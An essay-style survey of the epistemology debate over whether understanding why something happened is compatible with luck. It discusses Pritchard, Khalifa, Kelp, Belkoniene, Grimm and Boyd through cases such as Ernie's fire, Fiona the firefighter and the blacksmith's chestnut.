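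In Grimm's counterexample, he is chopping onions and his eyes are watering. He thinks he understands why if he can name the onions as the cause, although someone who knows about the sulphur compounds understands it better. Pritchard replies that if Grimm claimed to understand and then could only point at the onions, his listeners would feel misled. That seems true of listeners who wanted to know how onions have this effect. But in a kitchen, "I understand why my eyes are watering, it's the onions" is an ordinary remark, and nobody would feel misled by it.

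In *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, Lawler makes the contrast more precise with a question from the philosopher Bradford Skow. When someone names a cause, we can ask, "What does that have to do with it?" The chemist can't answer this about the oxygen. On Lawler's account, knowing why something happened requires only knowing that a certain factor caused it, while understanding why also requires information about the facts or principles that connect the cause to the effect.

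Lawler supports the claim about knowledge with the example of the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Many people know that it happened partly because a housing bubble burst, but few could say what would have changed if the bubble had been smaller or had burst later. Even experts may be unable to. It would be odd to tell all these people that they know the cause but don't know why the crisis happened.

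### Was Ernie lucky only in his evidence?

Ernie is Pritchard's example of understanding without knowledge. A critic can deny that Ernie understands or argue that he knows, and Khalifa does both. His doubts about Ernie's understanding come from his own account of grasping, but his argument about knowledge doesn't depend on that account. Khalifa retells the story with a faulty breaker box as the cause of the fire, and asks what could easily have been different in each case.

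| Case | What the person believes | What could easily have been different |
|---|---|---|
| Bonnie's barn | There is a barn in the field | The field could have contained a façade instead of a barn |
| A fire case that really matched Bonnie's | A faulty breaker box caused the fire | Something resembling a faulty breaker box could have caused the fire |
| The fire case as Pritchard tells it | A faulty breaker box caused the fire | A party guest could have answered instead of a fire officer |

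In Bonnie's case, what her belief is about could have been different, whereas in Ernie's case the cause of the fire stays the same and only his informant changes. An informant's testimony is evidence, so Khalifa concludes that Ernie was lucky only in his evidence, like a bystander who sees a bank robber's face when the robber's mask slips. Since that kind of luck is compatible with knowledge, Ernie may well know why his house burnt down. Grimm said much the same about the child who happened to choose the one accurate book about the capital of Austria.

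When Khalifa presented this argument, people often suggested a repair. In the repaired case, the party guests would only have been guessing, but all their guesses would have matched the real officer's answer, so asking someone else wouldn't have changed what the householder heard. Khalifa replies that this makes matters worse for Pritchard. The householder's belief is now less likely to have been false than Ernie's, and in the nearest situations where it is false, the guests have guessed differently and given him different evidence.

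Khalifa's comparison shows that Ernie's case differs from Bonnie's, but it doesn't show that Ernie knows, because a person can be lucky in his evidence and also lucky in a way that prevents knowledge. With worse luck, the bystander would have formed no belief about the robber, whereas Ernie would have formed a false one about the fire. Whether Ernie's belief is safe depends on what "in the same way" means in the safety principle. His belief is unsafe if he formed it by asking someone in a fire officer's uniform, since he could easily have gone wrong that way, but safe if he formed it by asking this particular officer. Khalifa's description favours the first reading, since he says that Ernie would have used the same ability to pick out experts had he asked a party guest.

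### The instrument that nearly failed

In 2014 Pritchard gave a new pair of cases that don't involve an informant. A chemist called Kate uses an instrument to find out what caused a reaction, and it correctly indicates oxygen. In the first version, the instrument is malfunctioning and gives the right result by chance. In the second, it is working properly, but it nearly malfunctioned, and Kate wouldn't have noticed if it had. In most nearby situations where she uses it, it is faulty. Pritchard says that Kate doesn't know the cause in either version, but that in the second she understands why the reaction happened.

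Kate has a better claim than Ernie to credit for her success, because she ran the test herself. But her case doesn't clearly escape Khalifa's objection. Oxygen causes the reaction in all of the nearby situations. They differ in whether the instrument works, and so in what reading Kate sees, and a reading is evidence just as a fire officer's answer is. The case would match Bonnie's only if some other substance could easily have caused the reaction without Kate noticing any difference.

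Kate's luck is worse than the bystander's because a faulty instrument would have misled her, but this does not obviously prevent her from knowing. Kelp describes a similar case in which Elmo comes downstairs, looks at a reliable grandfather clock, and sees that it is 8:22. A demon wants him to believe that it is 8:22 and would have set the clock to that time if he had come down at any other. Because Elmo happens to come down at 8:22, the demon does nothing. Kelp thinks that Elmo knows what time it is, although he could very easily have been wrong. Anyone who agrees should hesitate to deny that Kate knows what caused the reaction.

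### Kelp's two replies

Kelp uses the clock to defend the received view. If a person can know something through an unsafe belief, Ernie may know why his house burnt down, and his case no longer shows that someone can understand without knowing. Kelp admits that many people feel that Bonnie and Ernie don't know. He attributes this to a rule of thumb that someone who could easily have been wrong doesn't know. The rule is usually right, but on his view it fails in cases like these.

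His other reply is for those who still insist that Ernie doesn't know. On this account, a person understands why something happened if she knows enough that she would be at least highly likely to give a well-founded explanation. An explanation is well-founded if it goes back to someone who knows why the thing happened. Ernie's explanation goes back to the fire officer, who does know, while Bert's goes back to a party guest who made it up. The account therefore distinguishes the two men without treating understanding as an achievement.

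A drawback of Kelp's account is that it gives up the simplest form of the received view, since Ernie would understand why his house burnt down without himself knowing why. The account also has trouble with Malfatti's example of Lilith, a teacher who is the first person to work out why there are so many rats in the south of India. She doesn't believe her own explanation, so she doesn't know it, and her pupils' explanation doesn't go back to anyone who knew it. Kelp's account therefore seems to imply, implausibly, that the pupils don't understand why there are so many rats.

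Kelp also offers a counterexample to Pritchard. Zoe sees a man shot in the head and concludes that he died because of the shot. She is right, but the man was also having a heart attack that would have killed him if the shot had come a second later. Nothing went wrong in how Zoe formed her belief, so her luck is environmental, and Pritchard's account should imply that she understands. Kelp's intuition is that she neither knows nor understands why the man died.

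This intuition is hard to share. The shot killed the man, and Zoe saw it happen. Lawler discusses a similar case in which Anne shoots Carl, and Bob would have shot him if she hadn't. Lawler thinks it is still true that Carl died because Anne shot him. That doesn't settle whether Zoe knows, but a second possible cause doesn't obviously stop her from understanding what the first one did.

### Understanding that comes easily

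Pritchard has another reason for thinking that understanding is an achievement. He thinks achievements are valuable for their own sake. If a mere success and an achievement had the same practical results, you would prefer the achievement, and he thinks you would be right. If understanding is always an achievement, that would explain why people value it more than knowledge.

But lifting a mug of tea is also a success due to ability, and nobody admires it. Pritchard therefore distinguishes weak achievements, which are any successes due to ability, from strong achievements, which also involve overcoming a significant obstacle or using significant ability. He claims that understanding is always a strong achievement.

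Whiting gives three counterexamples. A gardener walks past his lettuces, sees slugs eating them, and understands why they are failing. A father watches his son knock over a glass, and understands why there is milk on the floor. Neither man overcomes a significant obstacle or uses much ability. Pritchard could lower the standard for "significant" until both cases qualify, but then lifting the mug would probably qualify too. In the third case, the gardener's son tells him that slugs are eating the lettuces. The gardener now understands why they are failing, but his son deserves most of the credit, so his understanding isn't even a weak achievement.

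Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, add two cases. Lauren works out that her tumble-dryer has stopped because someone unplugged it, which is much easier than working out why M-theory in physics requires eleven dimensions. Forrest, a fire officer with a few weeks' training and no great talent, looks at a burnt house, notices the faulty wiring, and calls it a "no-brainer". He understands why the house burnt down, although he couldn't say much more than that faulty wiring causes fires.

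Lawler thinks most of these examples fail as they stand. An experienced furniture mover carries a sofa easily, but only because he has an ability that beginners lack. Lauren similarly draws on knowledge of plugs, cables and electricity, which we overlook because nearly everyone has it. Pritchard can say that the gardener whose son tells him about the slugs has learned only what the cause is, not how it produced the effect.

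In Lawler's better example, Tina hears from a reliable person that chopping an onion releases an irritant gas, which stimulates tears. This tells her what the onion has to do with her watering eyes, and Pritchard allows that such a rudimentary explanation gives a limited understanding. Yet Tina got the whole explanation from someone else and only had to follow one fairly complicated sentence, so her understanding isn't a strong achievement. If Pritchard denied that she understands, he would have difficulty crediting Ernie with understanding, since Ernie also learned the cause of his fire from a short answer.

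Whiting doubts that achievement would explain the value of understanding, even if understanding always came from an achievement. Climbing Mount Everest is a valuable achievement, but it doesn't follow that sitting on the summit is valuable, even if climbing is the only way to get there. Similarly, the value of an achievement could explain why it is good to *come* to understand something, but not why it is good to go on understanding it.

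Carter and Gordon disagree with Pritchard about which kind of understanding is valuable. They think people prize rich objectual understanding of a broad subject. Someone who has it can answer many questions about how things would have gone under other conditions, and can easily fit new information into what she already believes. An expert on combustion who studies Forrest's burnt house has this kind of understanding, and so does anyone who understands why M-theory needs eleven dimensions. Forrest and Lauren lack it, which is why their understanding seems unremarkable. If Carter and Gordon are right, we can learn little from Ernie's case about whether the most valuable kind of understanding can be lucky, because he understands only why one house burnt down.

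### If understanding is not always an achievement

Pritchard's verdict on Ernie could be correct even if understanding is not always an achievement. Carter and Gordon assume the verdict is correct, and Whiting grants it despite his suspicions. They reject only the claim that understanding always requires an achievement. Lawler's distinction between knowing a cause and understanding how it produced its effect also holds in that case, since it concerns what a person believes rather than how much credit she deserves for it.

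Lawler's distinction rules out the view that understanding why something happened is just knowing what caused it, but it doesn't show that understanding can be lucky. A defender of the received view can say that understanding requires knowing both what the cause was and how it led to the effect. Lawler calls this "non-shallow" knowledge why, and leaves open whether understanding differs from it in some further way. If understanding consists of this fuller knowledge, any luck that prevents the knowledge also prevents the understanding.

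Pritchard loses his explanation of why environmental luck is harmless. Suppose a prankster has put rubber slugs on diseased lettuces in all the other beds near the gardener's, and the gardener could easily have stopped at one of those instead. If Ernie understands why his house burnt down, the gardener surely understands why the lettuces in front of him are failing. Yet he has no strong achievement to protect his understanding from luck. Weak achievement would protect it, because he saw the slugs himself, but it wouldn't protect Ernie's, because Ernie depended on the fire officer.

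A simpler explanation covers both men. The gardener believes what he does because of real slugs, and the fire officer told Ernie what he did because of the faulty wiring. The wiring had no such influence in Bert's case. On this view, understanding requires a connection between the explanation a person accepts and what happened, but the person doesn't have to deserve credit for that connection. Ernie's case cannot show how strong the connection has to be, because the cause of his fire never varies. The harder test is a case in which something else could easily have caused the fire and left the same evidence.

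## The firefighter who did not rule out a second cause

Khalifa built such a case around a firefighter called Fiona. She does exemplary work investigating a house fire and collects all the evidence available from the embers. She correctly concludes that a faulty breaker box caused the fire. But a grounding wire shorted at the same moment the breaker box failed. Neither fault caused the other, and the wire played no part in the fire. If the wire had caused the fire instead, perhaps leaving the same burn patterns, Fiona would have found the same evidence and still blamed the breaker box.

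Khalifa returned to the story in a chapter called *Lucky Understanding* (2017). In that version, which Belkoniene quotes, Fiona has a colleague, Carmen, who considers both the breaker box and the wire. Carmen has all of Fiona's evidence, and she also rules out the wire by taking voltmeter readings at different points in the house.

Nobody told Fiona what caused the fire, so her case doesn't depend on whom she happened to ask. It also avoids the objection that Ernie was lucky only in his evidence, because Fiona's evidence would have been the same whichever fault had caused the fire. She is in the same position as Bonnie among the barn façades. Khalifa thinks any real test of environmentally lucky understanding must follow this pattern:

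- The person correctly believes that one thing explains another. She believes it because the explanation is correct and because she has used a reliable ability to evaluate explanations.
- In a nearby world, everything is the same except that a different explanation is correct. She uses the same ability and forms the same belief, but it is false.

Khalifa points out that delicate causal structures like this one, in which one cause could easily have taken the place of another, are far more common than counties full of fake barns.

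### Grasping as the evaluation of explanations

Khalifa denies that Fiona fully understands why the house burnt down. He bases this on his account of grasping, which he defends in four steps.

1. Understanding why something happened requires a true belief about what explains it.
2. That belief must result from reliable cognitive abilities.
3. Someone who reliably forms true beliefs about explanations must be able to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones.
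4. Understanding therefore requires a reliable ability to evaluate explanations.

Kvanvig would reject the second step, since he thinks it doesn't matter how a person came by her explanation. But Khalifa is arguing against people like Pritchard, who accept that step.

A person evaluating explanations starts with several candidates and some evidence. She works out what evidence there would be if each candidate were correct, and compares this with the evidence she has. For example, if an arsonist had used petrol, there would probably be traces of it on the floor, so their absence counts against arson. If all goes well, only correct explanations are left. Khalifa calls a person a reliable evaluator if the beliefs she forms in this way could not easily have been false.

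Khalifa thinks this ability matters more to understanding than a talent for finding good informants. Tommy can tell real fire officers from party guests, but he would believe an incorrect explanation from a real officer and disbelieve a correct one from a guest. Khalifa says it is at least an open question whether Tommy understands why his house caught fire. Testimony can still provide understanding, but only to the extent that it helps the listener evaluate explanations for herself.

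This may seem to ask too much of ordinary people. Khalifa replies that the explanations a person must be able to tell apart depend on the context, so a student needs to rule out fewer rivals than a researcher. If some people understand something without evaluating any explanations, he thinks their understanding is correspondingly modest.

### The Rival Explanation Argument

Khalifa then argues that nobody in Fiona's position can have the required ability.

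1. If a person's understanding is environmentally lucky, she reached her true explanation without ruling out a rival explanation that could easily have been true.
2. Someone who doesn't rule out such a rival is not a reliable evaluator of explanations.
3. So if a person's understanding is environmentally lucky, her explanation doesn't come from a reliable ability.
4. But understanding requires an explanation that does come from a reliable ability.
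5. So understanding is never environmentally lucky.

The first premise describes what happened to Fiona, who never ruled out the wire. Pritchard accepts the fourth. Khalifa therefore expects his opponents to attack the second premise, and he defends it at greater length.

Khalifa first says that the demand is modest, because Fiona only has to rule out causes that could easily have been the real one, not a meteorite. He also compares her with Keisha, a colleague who appears in the earlier version of the story and has no voltmeter. Keisha realises that a shorted wire could easily have caused the fire, so she concludes only that it was either the breaker box or the wire. Khalifa thinks Keisha is clearly a more reliable evaluator than Fiona.

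That seems right, but it doesn't help him much. If the owner asked why the house burnt down, Keisha couldn't say which fault was responsible, whereas Fiona would give the correct answer. Keisha is more careful, but it would be strange to say that she understands the fire better. So a more reliable evaluator doesn't always have better understanding.

His other support comes from controlled experiments, which scientists design to rule out rival explanations. The philosopher James Woodward has described what an ideal intervention in such an experiment would be like. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and they toss a coin to decide which patients take it. In plain words, Woodward's four conditions are:

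- The coin toss causes patients to take the drug or not to take it.
- It overrides everything else that might have influenced whether they take it, such as their own wishes.
- It affects their blood pressure only through the drug. If the nurses gave the patients on the drug more attention, the attention might explain the improvement.
- It is not correlated with any other cause of changes in blood pressure. If the drug group happened to be younger, their age might explain the result.

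If an experiment meets these conditions, the researchers can attribute a difference in blood pressure to the drug. Nobody can repeat the fire at Fiona's house under controlled conditions, but Khalifa says that investigators without an experiment generally try to approximate the evidence one would have given them. Woodward calls his conditions a "regulative ideal", and Carmen comes closer to that ideal than Fiona does.

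The comparison with experiments shows that people should rule out rival explanations if they want to find the correct one and be sure of it, but not that someone who has the correct explanation without ruling out its rivals fails to understand. Kvanvig could agree with everything Woodward says about experiments and add that experiments are a good way to reach understanding, not part of what understanding is.

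Pritchard has a different reply, which concerns the word "reliable". He thinks that understanding comes from reliable abilities, but he would say that Bonnie's eyesight is reliable even though her belief about the barn could easily have been false. Khalifa's own pattern for a test case also describes someone who uses a reliable ability and could easily have been wrong. If being reliable means that one's beliefs could not easily have been false, no case can fit that pattern, and Fiona fails whatever the details of her case. If it means only that an ability usually works, Fiona may well be reliable, because two electrical faults seldom occur at the same moment. The second premise is true in the stricter sense of "reliable", but Pritchard has accepted the fourth premise only in the weaker sense.

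### What the voltmeter adds

Invented numbers can illustrate how Carmen's evidence differs from Fiona's. Suppose that before anyone inspects the house, there is a 50% chance of arson, a 37.5% chance that the breaker box caused the fire, and a 12.5% chance that the wire did. The investigators then find a burn pattern. To update the probabilities, they multiply each one by the chance of finding that pattern if that cause were real, and scale the results so they add up to 100%. They then do the same with a voltmeter reading.

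| Cause | Before the inspection | Chance of the burn pattern, given this cause | After the burn pattern | Chance of the reading, given this cause | After the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker box | 37.5% | 80% | 73.2% | 90% | 98.8% |
| Grounding wire | 12.5% | 80% | 24.4% | 3% | 1.1% |
| Arson | 50% | 2% | 2.4% | 3% | 0.1% |

The burn pattern makes arson very unlikely and almost doubles the probability that the breaker box caused the fire, so Fiona has learned a lot. But the breaker box is still three times as likely as the wire, just as it was before she found the pattern. The pattern fits both causes equally well, so it multiplies the odds between them by 80/80, which is 1. More evidence of that kind wouldn't help her decide between them. The voltmeter reading is thirty times as likely if the breaker box was to blame than if the wire was, so it raises the odds from 3:1 to 90:1.

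With these numbers, Fiona's evidence leaves almost a one in four chance that the wire caused the fire. If she has the information to see this, she doesn't seem justified in simply believing that the breaker box caused it.

### Is lucky understanding second best?

Some people will still feel that Fiona understands why the house burnt down. Khalifa's reply allows them to keep this intuition. Understanding comes in degrees, so Fiona may have some, but someone who could rule out the wire would understand the fire better, other things being equal. Lucky understanding would then be possible, but only as a "second-rate surrogate" for explanatory knowledge. The received view would correctly describe the best kind of understanding, which lesser kinds approximate.

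In *Scientific Understanding*, Höhl sets out the theory of degrees that Khalifa later developed. One person can understand why something happened better than another by grasping more of the correct explanations and the relations between them, which Khalifa calls the explanatory nexus. Her grasp can also be better by being closer to scientific knowledge, which he defines as a safe belief about an explanation, where the safety comes from how she evaluated it. A scientific evaluation has three stages: considering plausible explanations, comparing them, and forming beliefs based on the comparison. Fiona omits the wire at the first stage, so the comparison can't correct her mistake.

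Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, formalizes degrees of understanding in a logic that can express that one person understands better than another why something is so. In this logic, a person understands only if the same explanation is available to her in every situation she can't rule out. Wei's example is a forest fire that might be due to lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line. Someone who can't tell which it was could combine the possibilities into one either/or explanation, but the logic gives that explanation a lower grade because it doesn't identify the actual cause.

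Keisha has only an either/or explanation of the house fire, so on this account she understands it less well than Carmen, if she understands it at all. Fiona can't rule out the wire either, so her true belief about the breaker box doesn't give her the single explanation she needs. But Wei assumes that understanding works this way rather than arguing for it. The logic makes the received view's account of degrees of understanding more precise but doesn't give Pritchard or Kvanvig a reason to accept it.

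Belkoniene, in *Rational Understanding* (2023), measures degrees of understanding differently, by how far a person's explanation departs from the best possible answer to the question. He calls that answer the whole truth about the phenomenon. He takes from Elgin the example of a second grader who believes that humans evolved from apes, when in fact humans and apes share a common ancestor. We might say that she understands human evolution, but we wouldn't say so of a biologist who believed the same thing, because the standard for understanding something at all depends on whom we are assessing and why. We can still compare the child with a biologist who gets it right by measuring both of their explanations against the whole truth.

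On this scale, it doesn't matter how easily a person could have been wrong. Fiona could have the highest degree of understanding if her explanation of the fire matched the full, true explanation. Since the shorted wire contributed nothing to the fire, the best explanation of why the house burnt down may not need to mention it.

Khalifa needs some reason to think that Carmen understands the fire better than Fiona does, apart from the fact that her belief is safer. As Belkoniene reports, he offers four:

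- Carmen sees how the two possible explanations are related to each other and to the voltmeter readings, so her beliefs form a more coherent whole.
- She can answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, she can say how the readings would have differed if the wire had caused the fire.
- She has more true beliefs about the fire, such as the belief that the wire would not have burnt the house down even if the breaker box had been sound.
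- Her belief is a greater cognitive achievement, because she ruled out a particularly difficult rival.

### Fiona with good reason to dismiss the wire

Belkoniene objects that Fiona may not be justified in blaming the breaker box in the original case. Fiona and Carmen are both experienced firefighters with the same information about the house, so Fiona also has reason to suspect the wire, but she doesn't check it. The case might then show only that the fullest understanding requires justification, which is a weaker requirement than knowledge, as Gettier's examples showed.

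In his revised case, officials have recently decided to equip every house in the city with a new type of grounding wire that can't short. Fiona knows this because she helped install some of the new wires. But the workers missed one house, the one that burnt down. The fire has damaged its old wire so badly that Fiona can't recognise it by looking. Carmen arrives later and knows that the house still had its old wire, so she takes the voltmeter readings.

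Fiona now has good reason to dismiss the wire. In the numerical illustration, she would start by giving the wire a probability of perhaps one in a million instead of 12.5%. The burn pattern still wouldn't change the odds between the breaker box and the wire, but they would have overwhelmingly favoured the breaker box from the start. Yet she could easily have been wrong about this house, because its old wire really did short. Her belief is justified but unsafe, and Belkoniene concludes that she doesn't know why the house burnt down. He still thinks she understands why it did as well as Carmen does, and he examines the four alleged advantages in turn.

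Fiona can see how the two explanations are related without knowing which wire was in the house. She knows that an old wire could have caused a fire like this one, and that voltmeter readings would have revealed it. Carmen therefore has no clear advantage in coherence. Even if she had one, it couldn't give Khalifa much independent support, because he argues in *Must Understanding Be Coherent?* that theories of coherence place plausible demands on understanding only where they repeat the demands of his own account.

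Belkoniene says much the same about "what if" questions. Fiona can work out what the voltmeter would have shown if an old wire had caused the fire. This is true, but Carmen keeps some of her second advantage because she can answer other questions that Fiona gets wrong. Suppose someone asks whether the house would have had any electrical fault that night if the breaker box had been sound. Fiona will say no because she thinks the house had a new wire, whereas Carmen will correctly say yes because the grounding wire shorted independently.

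Belkoniene admits that Carmen also keeps her third, since she knows that the house had an old wire and that it shorted. But he denies that these facts would add anything to Fiona's understanding of what led to the fire. Whether they would depends on what we want to understand. An electrician who wants to know everything that was wrong with the house would learn more from Carmen. But if the question is how this fire started, Fiona can describe the whole process from the breaker box to the flames, and the other fault had no part in it.

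The fourth advantage remains too, since Carmen did rule out a difficult rival. But this makes her understanding better only if understanding improves as it comes closer to scientific knowledge, and Belkoniene and Khalifa disagree about whether it does. Examples like the gardener who sees slugs eating his lettuces also make it doubtful that a greater achievement always brings better understanding. Someone who struggled to solve the case of the burnt house would not understand it better than someone who found it easy just because of the struggle.

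The two women now differ mainly in how much they know about the wiring. As Höhl explains, Khalifa's principle about scientific knowledge compares people when other things are equal. Here they are not equal, because Carmen has more information than Fiona as well as a safer belief, so we can't tell whether the safety of her belief improves her understanding. A fairer comparison would be difficult to construct, because Fiona would need readings that rule out the wire to have the same evidence about it as Carmen, and then she would no longer be lucky.

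A defender of Khalifa could object that the revised case adds a new defect. Fiona dismisses the wire because she falsely believes that the house has a new one, and a false belief also helped mislead Smith in Gettier's coin case. Belkoniene's account of factivity suggests an answer. On his account, a truth is central to understanding something if denying it would substantially change how the explanation works. Whether the house had an old wire or a new one makes no difference to how the breaker box started the fire, so Fiona's mistake is peripheral. She would lose her justification if she learned the truth about the wire, but her account of the fire would still be correct.

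Both sides assume that Fiona lacks knowledge because she could easily have been wrong. In *Luck and normative achievements*, Guindon (2025) argues that knowledge does not require safety, and Kelp uses his clock example to argue the same. If they are right, the received view could allow that Fiona both knows and understands why the house burnt down.

### Believing one explanation because of another

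Khalifa also objects to the usual examples of intervening luck. When a party guest happens to tell Bert the true cause of his fire, Bert is lucky in the testimony he receives. In a case of intervening luck that properly concerns explanations, according to the schema that Belkoniene quotes, three things are true:

- The person correctly believes that one fact explains why something happened.
- She believes this because a different fact also explains it, and not because of the explanation she accepts.
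- In a nearby world where everything else is the same, her belief is false.

For example, suppose the breaker box and the grounding wire both overheated the same wooden beam until it caught fire, though either could have ignited it alone. Fiona finds a scorch mark left by the wire, thinks the breaker box made it, and concludes that the breaker box caused the fire. Her belief is true, because the breaker box did help cause the fire. But if the breaker box had been working properly, the wire would have left the same mark and she would have reached the same conclusion.

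Belkoniene agrees that Fiona would not fully understand this fire, but he thinks this is because her explanation is incomplete. Any case that fits the schema contains two correct explanations, and the person has only one of them. Someone who isn't lucky in this way can understand better because they can have both. On his view, Fiona can still understand the fire to some degree, and luck itself does not reduce her understanding.

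To test this diagnosis, we can complete Fiona's explanation without removing the luck. Suppose she also finds a scorch mark that the breaker box made, but thinks the wire made it. She now correctly believes that both faults heated the beam, but her evidence for each fault is a mark that the other one made. Her only mistake is about which fault made which mark. If incompleteness was the only problem, and her beliefs are justified, she now fully understands the fire. Grimm would presumably say that she doesn't, because her beliefs are connected to the wrong facts.

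The diagnosis also doesn't explain the cases that first made intervening luck seem harmful. When Albert hallucinates his dog knocking over the vase, the drug causes his belief but isn't a second explanation of why the vase fell, so his case doesn't fit the schema. His explanation isn't incomplete either, since a sober witness would give the same one. Belkoniene must either accept that Albert can understand why the vase fell as well as the witness does, or find a flaw in Albert's understanding other than incompleteness.

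## The chestnut, the old breaker box and being right about an exception

Fiona could easily have been wrong because the burnt house contained a second fault. People can also be lucky when they explain an exception, an event with a different cause from nearly all the events that look like it. Grimm gives an example adapted from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which Becky notices a chestnut on a blacksmith's anvil. The blacksmith swings his hammer, and the chestnut flies apart the instant the hammer touches it. Becky concludes that the hammer shattered it.

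On almost any other day, Becky would have been wrong to think that the hammer shattered the chestnut. The blacksmith usually heats the anvil until the chestnuts on it burst by themselves, and he times his swing so that the hammer grazes each one just as it explodes. Today he forgot to heat the anvil, so the blow did shatter the chestnut. Becky knows nothing about the trick, and if she had watched him perform it all afternoon, she would have credited the hammer every time.

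Grimm uses the case against Kvanvig. He thinks Becky doesn't understand why the chestnut shattered, because in that shop she would have named the wrong cause 99 times out of 100. He compares her to a driver who admires one fake barn after another and then admires a real one in the same way. The comparison fits Becky, as it fits Fiona but not Ernie, because a hot anvil would have given her exactly the same evidence.

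### What the luck has to affect

Boyd (2020), in *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding*, agrees that environmental luck destroys understanding, but thinks most of the cases in this debate test the wrong thing. We assess a single belief when we ask whether Bonnie knows there is a barn in the field, but Boyd argues that judging whether someone understands means assessing her mental representation of a relational structure, that is, her picture of how several things depend on one another.

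Suppose a cat knocks a wine glass off a table and it breaks. To understand why, the owner has to see how several facts fit together: the cat pushed the glass, the glass was fragile, the tiles were hard, and fragile things tend to shatter when they fall onto hard surfaces. These relations must hold, and he must have come to believe in them by a good process, not by wishful thinking because he didn't want the blame. Boyd leaves open whether this structure of related facts is just a set of propositions, and whether understanding is a kind of knowledge.

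If we assess a structure, then the luck that matters is luck in whether that structure holds. Boyd therefore separates two questions, which in plain words are:

- Can someone understand if, because of her surroundings, a belief she relies on could easily have been false?
- Can someone's representation of a structure count as understanding if, because of her surroundings, the structure could easily have failed to hold while she represented it in the same way?

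Boyd is willing to answer yes to the first question but answers no to the second, and he thinks Pritchard's and Kvanvig's cases bear only on the first. If Ernie had asked a party guest, he might have heard that a cigar set fire to some oily rags, and he would then have had different beliefs and built a different structure out of them. Boyd counts a person's beliefs among the circumstances in which she puts an explanation together, so he denies that Ernie would have represented the fire in the same way. On this view, Ernie was lucky only in his circumstances, much as Khalifa thinks he was lucky only in his evidence, and the same goes for the Comanche reader.

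So Boyd can agree with Pritchard that Ernie understands, and with Grimm that environmental luck destroys understanding. But a person's beliefs are not always easy to separate from the structure she builds out of them. The separation is clearest when a book lists facts and leaves the reader to connect them. The fire officer told Ernie that faulty wiring *caused* the fire, so the belief Ernie was lucky to acquire already contained a relation. Ernie still had to work out how wiring could start a fire. If the officer had explained that too, he would have given Ernie the whole structure, and it would be hard to say that Ernie was lucky only in acquiring his beliefs.

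### Claudius and the exceptional house

In Boyd's own case, the luck is in the part that the person works out for himself. Claudius is on his way home through a Rome that has electricity, and all the houses in his neighbourhood are on fire. He stops at Nero's house and asks a nearby electrician what happened. She is a trustworthy expert, there are no impostors around, and she correctly says that a faulty breaker box caused the fire. Claudius then uses what he knows about electricity to infer, also correctly, that without a working breaker box to control the current, the wires overheated and set the surrounding wood alight.

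Claudius doesn't know that officials recently installed new, lower-voltage breaker boxes in every house except Nero's. The new boxes also fail and start fires, but by giving off sparks that ignite the flammable materials Romans keep in their basements. If Claudius had stopped at Livia's house instead, an electrician would have told him, again correctly, that a faulty breaker box was to blame. He would have come up with the same story about overheated wires, and it would have been false. Boyd concludes that Claudius doesn't understand why Nero's house burnt down.

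The officials could easily have included Nero's house in their programme, and then sparks might have burnt it down too. This answers the objection that Livia's fire is a different fire, so a mistake about it would not show that Claudius could easily have been wrong about Nero's. Becky's case needs no such addition, because the same chestnut would have burst by itself if the blacksmith had remembered to heat the anvil.

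Boyd also argues that nobody can understand an exception without recognising that it is one. His example comes from chess, where a pawn normally captures a piece diagonally in front of it. Under the *en passant* rule, it can also capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares and landed beside it, as if that pawn had advanced only one. A beginner sees this happen, asks how it was possible, and is told that pawns can capture *en passant*. She now has a true belief, but she doesn't know when such captures are allowed, so she doesn't understand why this one was.

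Her problem differs from Claudius's, however. The capture was legal because the enemy pawn had just advanced two squares, and she doesn't know that, so she lacks the explanation. Claudius has the explanation, since he knows how the faulty box led to the burning wood. A rule is also part of what makes a chess move legal, so anyone who gets the rule wrong gets the explanation wrong. But Nero's house burnt down because of what happened inside it, whatever was true of other houses.

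Boyd's more general argument is about what understanding enables people to do. He says that someone who understands can give a correct explanation not just in the case in front of her but "in all cases that one takes to be relevantly similar". Claudius takes Livia's fire to be similar but would explain it wrongly.

It might seem more natural to say that Claudius understands Nero's fire and not Livia's. Boyd replies that in the similar case of the barns, we aren't tempted to say that a driver knows the real barn is a barn and merely fails to know this about the façades. Philosophers who think the driver does know the real barn is a barn won't be persuaded.

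### Which cases are similar?

Belkoniene agrees that Claudius doesn't know why Nero's house burnt down, but thinks he understands why. He distinguishes the ability to explain cases that really are similar from the ability to identify them. If Claudius came across another house in which an old breaker box had failed, he would explain the fire correctly. He goes wrong at Livia's house only because he hasn't heard about the new boxes. On this view, Claudius lacks information about the explanation's scope, the range of cases to which it applies, but he can still understand Nero's fire without knowing this about other houses.

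Becky can't tell a chestnut shattered by a hammer from one that burst from heat, but Belkoniene likewise says she understands why this particular chestnut shattered.

He supports this with an example from physics. Crystals produce sharp diffraction patterns when exposed to electromagnetic waves such as X-rays. Scientists attributed these patterns to a unit of atoms that repeats regularly in all three directions. In 1984 Dan Shechtman and colleagues reported sharp patterns from a material whose atoms don't repeat in this way. Such materials are now called quasicrystals, and anyone who had applied the old explanation to them would have been wrong. But Belkoniene argues that scientists had not misunderstood ordinary crystals and had only overestimated how widely their explanation applied.

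This is a serious problem for Boyd's condition. Before 1984, a physicist would presumably have taken a quasicrystal to be relevantly similar to a salt crystal and explained the quasicrystal's pattern wrongly. The condition then seems to imply that she didn't understand the salt crystal's pattern, which is hard to believe.

The example is less informative about luck, because physicists who studied salt were in little danger of picking up a quasicrystal by mistake. A closer parallel to Claudius would be a student who has never heard of quasicrystals and works in a laboratory where every sample is a quasicrystal except one, which is salt. She happens to pick up the salt and explains its pattern correctly. Belkoniene would say that she understands it. Someone who thinks Becky doesn't understand would probably disagree, and the history of crystallography gives them no reason to change their mind.

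### Testing whether scope is part of grasping

Claudius sees how the fire depended on the breaker box, so he meets Belkoniene's requirement for grasping. But in a footnote to his reply to Boyd, Belkoniene says that using an explanation in the relevant sense includes applying it to situations one takes to be relevantly similar, which is close to Boyd's condition. To keep his verdict, Belkoniene has to mean that a person can apply the explanation correctly where it holds, even if she also applies it where it doesn't.

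Grimm, following Woodward, explains grasping as the ability to answer "what if" questions. We can ask Becky some of these questions, along with a few about other chestnuts.

| Question | Becky's likely answer | Is she right? |
|---|---|---|
| Would this chestnut have shattered if the blacksmith had stopped his hammer in mid-swing? | No | Yes |
| Would it have shattered if the hammer had barely grazed it? | No | Yes |
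| What shattered the chestnut he used yesterday? | The hammer | No |
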